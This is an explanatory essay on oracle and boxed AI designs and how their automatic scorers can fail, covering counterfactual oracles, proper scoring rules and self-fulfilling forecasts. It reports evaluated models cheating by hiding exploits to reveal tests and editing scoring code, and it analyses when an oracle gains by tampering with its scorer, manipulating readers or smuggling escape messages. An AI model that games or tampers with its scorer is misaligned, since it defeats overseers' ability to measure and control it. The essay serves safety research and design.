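# How automatic scorers can fail in oracle and boxed AI designs

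## What are oracle and boxed AI designs, and what does a scorer do in them?

Boxing means confining an AI system so that it can affect the world only through channels its designers chose. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. Researchers proposed both for situations where someone wants to use a very capable AI but doesn't know whether its aims are safe. Many of the proposals include a scorer (also called an evaluator, grader or verifier), which is an automatic system that judges the AI's output. A scorer may be a few lines of code that compare two numbers, or it may be another AI model.

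Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, suggested in 1986 that people could confine machines of more than human ability and then study and use their outputs safely. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof" version of the singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) formally defined Chalmers's problem as the AI confinement problem and proposed a protocol for a more secure box. He claimed only that the protocol might delay the harm. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined various ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with such a narrow kind of AI. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) connected boxing with testing. A prudent team will test a powerful system heavily before using it, but the tests may also be dangerous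 if the system is at least as intelligent as a person.

Bloom and Multicore's *AI Boxing (Containment)* describes two difficulties, keeping the AI from interacting with the world and keeping it from persuading somebody to let it out. Some researchers doubt that any box could be guaranteed to work. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue this in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) using computability theory, the study of which problems programs can and cannot solve.

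### What a sealed AI can still do

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even an AI in a perfectly secure box can influence people through its answers, which its designers intend them to read and act on. An oracle might trick its controllers, feign benevolence, or try blackmail or bribery. It might also give answers that look harmless but nudge events towards its release much later.

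Some evidence on persuasion comes from informal role-play, in which one person plays the AI and tries to talk another, the guard, into opening the box. The LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* lists five experiments by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the guard had to listen for at least two hours, and 26 by Justin Corwin with no time limit. The "AI" won often, though not always. We can't use these games to estimate how often a real system would succeed, partly because Yudkowsky's guards were people who had approached him, and partly because the persuader was human. A superhuman persuader would probably do better.

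Armstrong and O'Rourke model the worst case rather than estimate the danger. The oracle receives a question and picks one output from the list *o*₁, *o*₂, ..., *o*ₙ, *e*. The numbered outputs mostly just end the run, while *e* leads, by whatever path, to the oracle's release, which brings the highest reward available. An oracle that maximises reward therefore picks *e*, whatever the question. This follows directly from the assumption that *e* exists and the oracle can find it, so the model is not evidence that real systems could do this. It serves as a standard for designs, because a design that stays safe here should stay safe with a weaker oracle.

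An oracle's answer can also change the world even if the oracle isn't scheming. For example, when an oracle publishes a forecast of a company's profit, investors and customers respond to it. In a toy version by Armstrong and O'Rourke, the actual profit equals 70 percent of what it would have been without the forecast, plus 60 percent of the forecast. If a company is on course to earn 6 and the oracle forecasts 6, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the honest forecast is wrong. The forecast that comes true is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. If the designers reward the oracle for the accuracy of its published forecasts, it does best by learning to announce 10.5 for a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast.

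### Reward, training and episodes

In this kind of training, the system produces an output, the scorer gives it a number called the reward, and the training procedure changes the system so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. If the oracle forecasts a profit of 6 and the company later reports 8, the scorer fetches the reported figure and returns a reward that is higher the smaller the gap between the two. The reward could be minus the square of the gap, which here is −4. The reported figure is the label, which is the correct answer or measured outcome with which the scorer compares the output.

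*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "reward process" for the program that computes the reward, the means of collecting the data it reads, and, in some systems, a way for people to correct the program. The paper also distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the AI actually receives. Training acts on the observed reward, which may differ from the intended one.

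An episode is one self-contained run, from question to score. Oracle designs often require the AI to care about its score in the current episode and about nothing that happens afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain this requirement with the example of an oracle that wants a high total score over many questions. It could give a series of answers that are each safe alone but together lead to its escape.

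It is less clear how designers would get an AI with so short a horizon. *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines the episode as the period beyond which training does not directly pressure the model to care about consequences. If training ran from January 1 to July 1, 2023, the episode could last six months at most, because later events could not have influenced any change to the model. But training within that limit can still produce a model with goals that extend past it, and in some cases a long-term goal might earn more reward than a short-term one. An oracle's indifference to the future is therefore an assumption about how training turned out, which a scorer that evaluates one answer at a time cannot confirm.

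### The three jobs of a scorer

In the profit example, the scorer supplies a training signal. Scorers in these designs also filter what leaves the box and grade evaluations, the tests people use to find out what a system can do and whether to rely on it. One program could fill all three roles for the profit oracle. It could reward forecasts during training, let through only answers that consist of a single plausible number, and compare a hundred old forecasts with the reported profits before anybody uses the oracle to invest money. A scoring mistake has different consequences in each role.

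An AI trained with a scorer picks up the scorer's flaws. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reproduces an example from Atari games. Researchers froze a reward model, a scorer that has learned from feedback what to reward, and trained a new agent against it. As training went on, the reward model's score for the agent rose while the agent's actual game score plummeted, so anyone watching only the reward would have seen steady progress. The damage may also outlast training. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that models may have already learned to exploit loopholes before they are evaluated.

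A scorer at the exit judges each answer before people see it. If it blocks a good forecast, people lose that forecast, but if it passes a manipulative answer, people will have read it, and fixing the scorer later can't undo that. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the pessimistic assumption that one such answer is enough to do the harm. The scorer therefore has to be right about even the worst answer the AI can find, whereas a scorer used in training can make some random errors because they tend to average out over many episodes.

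In an evaluation, a bad score misleads the people who use it to make decisions. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, met this problem when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is roughly how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an even chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard agent setup. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if those attempts were left out. METR considered none of these figures robust, so it judged the model's capability from the long-term trend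 and other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. Its staff read transcripts by hand so that cheating does not inflate the published results, but the extra checking delays those results.

### Integrity and validity

A scorer has validity if a high score means that the output is what the designers wanted. It has integrity if the AI cannot change how the scorer produces or records the score, or what data the scorer receives. NIST asks for both when it says that scoring functions must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming or subversion. A scorer can be well protected but measure the wrong thing, or it can measure the right thing but sit in a file that the AI can edit.

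Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. It counts as reward gaming when the AI exploits a flaw in what an intact scorer measures, which is a failure of validity. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, found an example in the logs of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. The task was to attack a server through one particular security flaw. Some models instead crashed the server with a generic denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a machine and needs no knowledge of the flaw. The models had not tampered with the scorer, but it counted the attack as a success because it did not distinguish a crashed server from an exploited flaw. At least 4.8 percent of the logs for that benchmark contained such a success.

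Reward tampering is interference with the scorer, its inputs or its record, so it is a failure of integrity. The standard example comes from the video game Super Mario World, where certain sequences of moves let a player run arbitrary code from inside the game. An agent could in theory use this to give itself a higher score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* called such examples "somewhat contrived" in 2018 and left open whether tampering would matter in practice. By 2025 it had turned up in ordinary testing. NIST cites METR, which observed models modifying the tests or the scoring code to raise their scores.

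The profit oracle could fail in both ways. It would be reward gaming if the oracle announced a profit of 10.5 and the announcement caused that profit. The reported figure would be genuine and the scorer's arithmetic correct, but the high score would no longer show that the oracle foresaw anything. It would be reward tampering if the oracle found a way to put a false profit into the database that the scorer reads.

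Papers have not always classified these failures the same way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a tomato-watering agent whose reward depends on what it observes. A bucket in one grid cell changes the agent's observations, and the agent receives the maximum reward by staying in that cell. The paper lists this under reward gaming. The example fits better with what Everitt and colleagues call tampering with the input to the reward function, because the reward formula is sound but receives false data.

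Reward gaming and tampering need different repairs. Designers can in principle fix reward gaming with a more accurate scorer, although *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* calls whether this works in practice one of the biggest open questions. One difficulty is that a loophole can look like a brilliant solution. The paper's example is move 37 by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A scorer that penalized everything unexpected would have penalized that move too. A more accurate scorer does nothing to prevent tampering, which requires stronger protection of the software, the hardware and the feedback that trains the scorer.

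Neither failure requires bad intent from the AI. According to NIST, a measurement depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, not on what the model intended.

### From the human reader to the machine

The weak point of a sealed oracle is the person who reads its answers, because the oracle could manipulate that person. In the main design that Armstrong and O'Rourke propose, the oracle can earn reward only in the occasional episodes when a random event hides its answer from people and an automated system judges it instead. Manipulating a reader then gains the oracle nothing. The argument holds "as long as the automated validation system is not vulnerable to manipulation".

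That condition makes safety depend on a machine instead of a person. Nobody can flatter or bribe a program that subtracts one number from another. But the program runs on hardware, reads its data from somewhere and writes its result somewhere, and what it measures may not be what its designers wanted. The system being scored has a reason to look for flaws in the scorer and may be far more capable than it, so it is unclear whether the scorer can keep the design safe.

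## How does the counterfactual oracle depend on its scorer?

Armstrong and O'Rourke call their main design the counterfactual oracle because it answers as if nobody would ever read the answer. The design switches the oracle off after it answers and before anyone looks, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers. With the shutdown alone, it would also gain nothing by being right, and its answers would be useless. The design therefore adds occasional episodes in which only a scorer sees the answer.

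### One episode, step by step

People ask the oracle for the value of a measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's profit three months from now, and it gives an answer *o*. Then a random event *E*, called the erasure, happens with a small probability that the designers choose.

Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read the answer. With an erasure, nobody ever reads it. The scorer stores the answer, waits three months, takes the profit from a source that the designers chose in advance, and pays a reward that depends on how close the answer was. In symbols, the reward is

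*R* = *I*ₑ · *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*ₑ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *S* is the scoring formula.

A counterfactual oracle that cares only about its reward in the current episode has no reason to give the escape answer *e* from the worst-case model, provided that it can't manipulate the scorer. If people read *e*, the episode has already ended with a reward of 0, and if the erasure happens, there is no reader to persuade.

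The random draw needs the same protection, though the paper doesn't discuss this. One common scoring formula, minus the squared error, is never above 0, so an episode without an erasure gives at least as much reward as any episode with one. An oracle that could influence the draw would therefore prevent erasures, and it would then have no reason to be accurate.

The scorer also limits what people can ask, because it needs the correct answer without anyone reading the oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. This question is only useful if someone tests the treatment when an erasure happens. Otherwise the scorer has no correct answer to compare with the oracle's, and the oracle has no incentive to make the answers people do read accurate. Designers can at least ask many questions in one episode by adding up the scores and giving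 the oracle the total as its reward if the erasure happens.

### Why an honest answer scores best

A proper scoring rule is a formula under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true expectation. There is one for every function *g* that is differentiable and strictly convex, which means that its graph is smooth and bends upwards everywhere:

*S*g(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*) *g*′(*o*).

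Here *g*′(*o*) is the slope of the graph at *o*. To see why the formula works, suppose the oracle expects *F* to be *m* on average. Its expected score is then *g*(*o*) + (*m* − *o*) *g*′(*o*), which is the height at *m* of the tangent line to the graph at *o*. Because the graph bends upwards, it lies above this line everywhere except at *o*. The expected score therefore equals *g*(*m*) when the oracle answers *m*, and is lower for any other answer.

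With *g*(*o*) = *o*², the formula becomes *F*² − (*F* − *o*)². The oracle can't affect *F*² in an erased episode, and the second term is minus the squared error. If a company is equally likely to earn 4 or 8, answering 6 gives an expected squared error of 4, and answering 8 gives one of 8.

Erasure changes which expectation the oracle reports. The oracle's expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by its expected score given an erasure. Its answer doesn't affect that probability, so the best answer is 𝔼(*F* | *E*), the expected value of *F* given an erasure. Nobody reads an erased answer, so it can't change *F*, and the oracle can't raise its reward by giving a self-confirming forecast.

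A proper scoring rule can still reward the wrong thing. Suppose the designers ask for a quantity's most likely value and the probability of that value. Armstrong and O'Rourke score the stated probability using a function *g* that is increasing as well as convex. An oracle that reports the true probability *p* of its chosen value then expects a score of *g*(*p*), so it does best by choosing the most likely value. If a designer instead used *g*(*o*) = (1 − *o*)², the oracle would still report probabilities honestly. But this *g* falls as the probability rises, so the oracle would do best by naming a value that can't occur and giving it a probability of 0, which would be reward gaming with an intact scorer.

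### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The network had to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, and was told only which company it was being asked about. When nobody saw the forecast, company number *i* earned 26 − *i*, so profits ranged from 25 down to 0. When people saw it, profits followed the 70 and 60 percent formula from the earlier example.

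The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in public ones. For the company on course to earn 6, the trained network forecasts 6 rather than the self-confirming 10.5, which no erased episode rewarded.

Each company still earns 30 percent more than its forecast. Even for a perfectly trained network, this gives a mean squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies, or a typical miss of more than 4 when the average undisturbed profit is 12.5. The error arises because the oracle forecasts what companies would earn if it stayed silent, but its users do receive its forecasts.

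The oracle answers as if nobody will read its answer, which suits some questions better than others. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. They therefore need a forecast of what would happen without a warning. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives an example where the assumption causes a problem. A founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. The answer affects how hard everyone works and how much money the startup receives. Because the oracle assumed she would never read the answer, its prediction is for circumstances that no longer hold once she does.

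The experiment shows that a network can learn from erased episodes alone, and how much accuracy it loses by doing so. It can't test whether the scorer is secure, because a network that turns a company's number into a profit figure has no way to attack anything.

### Scoring the forecasts that people read

Designers who agree with Heitzig might prefer to drop erasure and score the public forecasts with a proper scoring rule. Most work on these rules doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to McCarthy in 1956.

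For the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, the best public forecast under minus the squared error is the self-confirming 10.5. The score *F*² − (*F* − *o*)² is equivalent when nobody reads the forecast, because the oracle then can't affect the profit. When the forecast is public, the extra *F*² rewards the oracle for raising the profit. A forecast of 10.5 scores about 110, while a forecast of 20 makes the company earn 16.2 and scores 248, although it is wrong by 3.8. Higher forecasts score higher still.

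Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that the problem is general. They study forecasts that give a probability to each possible outcome. A forecast is a fixed point if it matches the forecaster's beliefs once the forecast is public. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest report scores best when forecasts have no influence. For every such rule, there are cases with exactly one fixed point in which some other forecast scores better, even when the world dampens the forecast's influence. If the relationship between forecasts and outcomes is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, setting aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

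The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecast has and on how many outcomes there are. With two outcomes and a known limit on the influence, designers can find a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they like. But every such rule makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others, and a model trained with it might forecast badly where accuracy matters little. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes under a standard quadratic rule, and the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities. Sizeable errors are therefore common in this toy model, but a real oracle's errors could be larger or smaller.

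Sometimes there are several fixed points, meaning forecasts that would be accurate if published. In another example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all fixed points. The quadratic rule gives an expected score of 0.82 for 10 and 90 percent but only 0.52 for 60 percent, because it rewards accurate forecasts more when they are confident. Since 10 and 90 percent score equally, the rule gives the AI no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run unlikely.

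Heitzig considers this freedom to choose among self-consistent answers more dangerous than the influence itself. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities that a mathematical rule determines in advance, so that it has nothing to choose. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead has a separate part of the system choose among such answers by explicit, audited criteria. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, keeps the single forecast but adds audits to the model. For yes-or-no questions, he finds a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, which strictly proper rules do not.

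Erasure avoids these problems because the forecast being scored has had no influence. The drawbacks are the inaccuracy in public episodes and the need for a scorer that keeps the answer secret as well as scoring it.

### What a weak scorer would do

Armstrong and O'Rourke state their condition on the scorer but don't work out what happens if it fails. Their reward formula makes this possible, with a few simplifying assumptions. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and let ε be the probability of an erasure. An honest answer scores *s* on average when the scorer judges it, so its expected reward is ε*s*. Suppose the oracle could instead give an answer that attacks the scorer. The attack succeeds with probability *q* and records a score of 1, and otherwise the answer scores 0. Its expected reward is ε*q*, so tampering wins when

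*q* > *s*.

Making erasure rarer does not weaken the motive to tamper, because the erasure probability cancels out. If designers make erasure a thousand times rarer, they divide both the reward for tampering and the reward for honesty by a thousand.

The motive to tamper is strongest on hard questions. If a failed attack scores zero, an attack must succeed more than 95 percent of the time to be worthwhile when an honest answer would score 0.95, but only more than 30 percent of the time when the oracle can barely answer and expects 0.3. If a failed attack still scores *t*, tampering wins when its chance of success *q* > (*s* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), where *s* is the expected score for an honest answer. With *s* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.75, the success rate that the oracle needs drops from 80 to 20 percent. If the answer could carry a complete honest forecast alongside the attack, *t* would equal *s* and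 any chance of success would make tampering worthwhile. This is a good reason to accept only a short number as an answer.

However, the oracle has to choose its answer before the random draw. If one episode in 100 has an erasure, people will read an average of 99 attacks from an oracle that always tampers before one reaches the scorer. They would easily notice program code in an answer to a question about profits, and could stop the system. Rare erasure therefore gives people more chances to notice tampering, though it doesn't reduce the oracle's incentive to tamper. An oracle that cares only about the current episode also has no reason to disguise the attack, because discovery doesn't lower its reward in that episode.

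I would not rely on this too much.

The protection fails if the oracle attacks the scorer by some means other than its answer. For example, it might interfere with the scorer through shared hardware while giving a plausible profit figure, and its readers would see only an ordinary forecast.

A scorer can also fail by leaking erased forecasts. If one in ten gets out, and investors react to it as they would to a public forecast, the best forecast under the squared-error rule for the company with an undisturbed profit of 6 rises only to about 6.08. If half get out, it rises to about 6.6. Small leaks do little harm here because the answer is one number with a moderate effect on profits. A leak is more serious if the oracle can write text, because someone may read an escape message in an episode that still earns the oracle a reward. The comparison is the same as for tampering, with *q* as the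 chance that the message gets out and works.

### Is a simple scorer secure?

In September 2019, users of the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, discussed whether designers could meet the condition on the scorer. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, described the design in terms of ordinary machine learning. In supervised learning, the training procedure compares each output with a label and adjusts the model to reduce the loss, a number that measures the distance between the two. An erasure means that the current episode becomes a training episode. Dai's version keeps the oracle's output in a protected system until the label exists, so that the output can't affect the label. A program then computes a simple distance between them. Dai argued that if nothing else has access to the output, reward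 hacking and self-confirming forecasts can't occur.

Alex Turner objected that this assumes too much, because the loss comes from a physical machine that the oracle's predictions can in principle affect, not from an ideal judge of correctness. Making the machine hard to hack "runs into the same problems as boxing", because the designers are still running a system that looks for ways to hurt them. Dai replied by asking whether the risk wasn't at least much smaller than with labels that people produce after seeing the output. The two positions are compatible. A subtraction offers far less to attack than a human reader, but Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument assumes an arbitrarily intelligent oracle, and reducing the risk isn't enough against such an oracle.

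Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, answered in the same discussion that gradient descent "won't optimize for this behavior". Gradient descent, the usual training procedure for neural networks, changes a model in small steps that reduce the loss. For a forecast *o*, a label *f* and the loss (*o* − *f*)², the procedure calculates how the loss would change if *o* moved slightly and *f* stayed fixed, which gives a slope of 2(*o* − *f*). That slope doesn't include any effect *o* might have on *f* or on the number in the scorer's memory. Training of this kind therefore doesn't push the model towards tampering, even where tampering would lower the recorded loss. Reinforcement learning can, because it strengthens whatever outputs earned a high reward, including outputs that earned it by tampering. Oesterheld and colleagues use a similar idea for public forecasts. If the training procedure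 repeatedly improves the forecast while holding the outcome fixed, the forecasts settle on a fixed point under suitable conditions, but nothing in the procedure selects the fixed point that scores best.

A trained model may pursue a goal that training shaped but didn't specify. Inner alignment is the problem of getting this goal to match the training objective, and Christiano thought scorer hacking was an example of this problem. He added that if a model did give itself a loss of zero, training would stop changing it and so wouldn't correct the fault.

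Dai first took this to mean that designers need a model that minimises the actual loss, which is the true distance between output and label, rather than the computed loss, which is the number the scorer produces. If the oracle forecasts 6 and the company reports 8, writing a zero into the scorer's record would lower the computed loss, but the forecast would still be off by 2. Only a model that minimises the computed loss would gain from this tampering. But the two kinds of model behave identically in every episode without tampering, so designers can't tell from the scores which one they have.

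Dai then noticed that the actual loss isn't a safe goal either. A model whose goal is to make its forecast match the label can change the label by escaping the box and making the company report 6. Designers need a model that minimises the actual loss while behaving as if it had no influence on the label, even when it does. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent", wondered whether training could produce it, and added a note to the original post recording the change of mind.

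| What the model minimises | Gains by falsifying the scorer's record? | Gains by changing the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Computed loss | Yes | Yes |
| Actual loss | No | Yes |
| Actual loss, treating the label as beyond its influence | No | No |

Even a perfect scorer would not be enough to make Dai's version of the design safe, because a model could try to leave the box for reasons unrelated to how the scorer calculates scores. Christiano's point rules out one way training could create such a model, but nobody in the discussion showed how likely the other ways are.

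The training procedure also affects whether the oracle optimises only for the current episode. Ofer, a commenter, described an algorithm that leaves a model unchanged when it succeeds and scrambles it completely when it fails. Although each decision depends on only one episode, the model that survives a long enough run will probably be one whose behaviour also leads to success in future episodes, which could include tampering now to secure a good score later. Ofer later agreed that the argument doesn't apply to gradient descent, but thought it might apply to evolutionary algorithms, which keep the models that do well and discard the rest.

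The random draw also helps keep an oracle from treating the scorer and people differently. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, by Christiano, describes a system that decides whether an episode will count for training only after the model has acted. If the model can't predict the decision, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the cases people use, so an oracle can't be honest with the scorer and manipulative towards people. But this guarantee covers only average behaviour. If an oracle gives a dangerous answer once in a million episodes, people will probably read that answer before the scorer has seen one like it.

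### Labels that other people can influence

For a three-month forecast, the scorer has to remain sound for three months, until the label arrives. Dai suggested that an oracle might foresee a hostile government or another AI taking control of its reward during that time. Its best answer would then be whatever the hostile party was going to reward. The oracle wouldn't have to tamper with anything itself, and protecting the distance calculation wouldn't help, because the fault would be in the data.

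Other oracles can also spoil the label, though less dramatically. Suppose an erasure happens and the users, who still want an answer, put the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle predicts this, its best answer is a forecast for a world in which people read the second oracle's forecast, rather than for a world without forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking the question again after an erasure.

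A group that runs a counterfactual oracle can hide only its own oracle's answers. A comment under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* imagines several groups that build their own counterfactual oracles for the stock market. Each group erases some answers, but on different occasions, so when one oracle's answer is hidden, the other groups' forecasts still move prices. The oracles could then learn from one another's influence and drift back towards manipulative forecasts. The commenter suggests that the groups use the same random draw to decide when to erase answers, which would require competitors to coordinate.

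### Learning from rare erasures

Rare erasure makes the oracle more useful, because people get to read more answers, but it also slows learning. If one episode in a thousand ends in an erasure, the oracle needs about 500,000 questions to collect 500 scored answers. For three-month forecasts, each score arrives three months after the answer.

The zeros from all the other episodes may also do harm if the oracle is trained on them as ordinary feedback, because good and bad answers alike then earn nothing. In expectation the zeros favour no answer over another, since they arrive whatever the oracle answers, but with limited data they can obscure the few informative scores. Designers can avoid this by not updating the model after an unerased episode, as in the company experiment.

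An untrained oracle gives more or less random answers. People would read nearly all of them, and one might happen to be dangerous. The chance that random text forms a working escape message is surely tiny, but it still makes sense to train the oracle first on old questions with known answers, then use erasure to keep it up to date. The scorer's security matters just as much in that first phase.

Holtman removes real erasures from the design, so users never lose an answer. His oracle uses a learned model of the world to build an imaginary version, called the planning world, in which people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that would best predict events there and displays it on the real screen. The answer can't influence anyone in the planning world because nobody there sees it.

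The drawback is that the oracle has to predict a situation it never observes. In the real world the screen is never blank, so the records contain no examples of what people do without an answer. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the erasures supply those examples. As a partial substitute, Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer gave them as little information about the present question as a blank screen would.

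*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead makes erasure an assumption in the question, so people ask how likely an event is if the system's output is deleted immediately. The paper warns that if the assumption is inconsistent with the training data, any probability could appear valid. Without real erasures, there may be no label to show that such an answer is wrong. Designers who avoid real erasures because of their drawbacks therefore lose the scorer's most direct check on the forecasts they want.

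## Which other designs rely on an automatic scorer?

The counterfactual oracle needs an automatic scorer because nobody may read the answers that earn it a reward. Other designs let people read every answer, or let the AI act as well as answer questions. They use a scorer to train the AI or to decide which of its outputs take effect. Some leave most of the judging to people and automate only the final comparison. The designers differ in how openly they discuss what would happen if the scorer failed.

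### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose its answer from a list *L* that the designers consider safe. In the simplest version, it can only answer yes or no, which is unlikely to persuade anyone to release it. For longer answers, the designers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only answers shorter than that.

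In one example, *L* is a list of companies and the oracle names the one whose shares will do best over the next week. People read the answer and act on it. At the end of the week the scorer looks up the share prices and pays the reward

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies. The paper doesn't define *r*(*o*), but the formula makes sense if it is the chosen company's rank, counting from 1 for the best performer. The best company then earns the oracle 1 and the worst earns it 0.

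On this reading, the formula doesn't quite match the question. Suppose that, of five companies, company A always comes second, while company B comes first 60 percent of the time and last 40 percent of the time. Naming A scores 0.75 and naming B scores 0.6 on average, so the oracle names A, which never does best. The scorer uses the right prices and calculates correctly, but the formula rewards a good average rank, and the designers wanted the most likely winner. They could give 1 for the top company and 0 for any other, although training would then get less information from each answer.

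Because people always read the answer, it can also make itself true, for example if investors buy the shares the oracle names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives an answer. They consider a question worst when the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

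The scorer also limits how designers can combine several short answers. Suppose they trust messages of up to 5 bits (32 possible answers), but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. This is safe if the scorer can check and reward one half before the other oracle starts. If it can only judge the two halves together, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message and receive its reward after the message has taken effect.

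For some questions, a scorer has no figure to look up. If people fund the research project that the oracle recommends, they learn how that project went but not whether another would have gone better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the recommended project and a random one from the same list, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did than the random one. People may judge this subjectively, in which case a machine would do little except pick the random project and record the reward.

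The exact reward matters here too. *Contest* (Stuart Armstrong, 2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles, describes a version that rewards the oracle only for whether its choice beat the random one. For example, most projects might be worth 1, while one is certain to be worth 2 and another has a 10 percent chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. An oracle rewarded more for a larger margin would pick the gamble, which is worth 10 on average, but an oracle rewarded equally for any win would pick the project worth 2, because the gamble usually loses.

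Armstrong and O'Rourke state that the scorer must resist manipulation for the counterfactual oracle, but leave this condition implicit for the low-bandwidth oracle. The low-bandwidth oracle's short answer offers some protection, since choosing one of a million projects conveys only about 20 bits, which leaves very little room for an attack on software. But it doesn't stop an attack by another route, and a person who judges the projects a year later may have been influenced in many ways in the meantime.

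### Sampling decisions for review

Paul Christiano's counterfactual oversight applies random selection to systems that act. *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that flips a biased coin before each decision. If the coin comes up heads, which has a small probability such as 0.001 percent, the system consults a person, who can take hours to respond. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say and acts on the prediction. At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a day would consult people about ten times a day.

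On those ten occasions, a scorer can compare the predicted feedback with the real feedback. The real feedback is a human judgement, so only the comparison is automatic. For the other 999,990 decisions, the system uses the prediction instead of human feedback, and nobody checks it. The predictor therefore acts as a second automatic judge. Christiano acknowledges that this adds a point of failure, but considers it minor compared with the existing ones. The channel to the person could already fail, the person could misunderstand the situation, or the code that responds to the judgement could contain a mistake.

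He acknowledges his main assumption, that all oversight needs the system to "go along with it", because a flexible system with a motive to cut people out would have many opportunities to do so. Designers must either remove every opportunity or make sure the system has no motive to use one, and consulting people at random does neither.

As with erasure, the system must be unable to predict the random draw. In the Arbital article on counterfactual oversight, Christiano says he would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator for this. That seems reasonable for ordinary machine learning, but much less so for the arbitrarily intelligent AI that Armstrong and O'Rourke assume.

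Wei Dai would let the people who produce labels see the oracle's question but never its output. Oversight can follow this rule if the person only says what to do in a given situation. But Christiano also hopes that people could review the machine's detailed plans, and a person who reads a plan can be persuaded by it. The scorer would then compare the prediction with a judgement that the system had helped to shape.

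### Questions from the 2019 contest

Armstrong's contest ran until the end of August 2019 and covered counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles. Entrants had to explain how the oracle would get its reward by the end of the episode, so anyone who proposed a question also had to propose a scorer.

In one entry to the *Contest*, Dai suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best future posts on the AI Alignment Forum. If an erasure happens, people write their posts without seeing the predictions. The scorer then uses a machine-learning model to measure how similar the predicted posts are to the actual posts with the most votes. If there is no erasure, researchers can read work that would otherwise have taken them months.

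Dai warned in the entry that the oracle might write text that attacks the similarity model, in which case designers might have to use a simpler measure. Unlike a subtraction, a similarity model has to process whatever text the oracle writes. But a simpler measure, such as counting shared words, would give a low score to a post that made the same argument in different words.

Other people supply the labels, and a commenter asked what would happen if another AI had written some of the winning posts to manipulate readers. The oracle would then reproduce the manipulation, and a perfect similarity model would reward it. Dai suggested using a private forum inside a research team, so that fewer people and machines could influence the labels.

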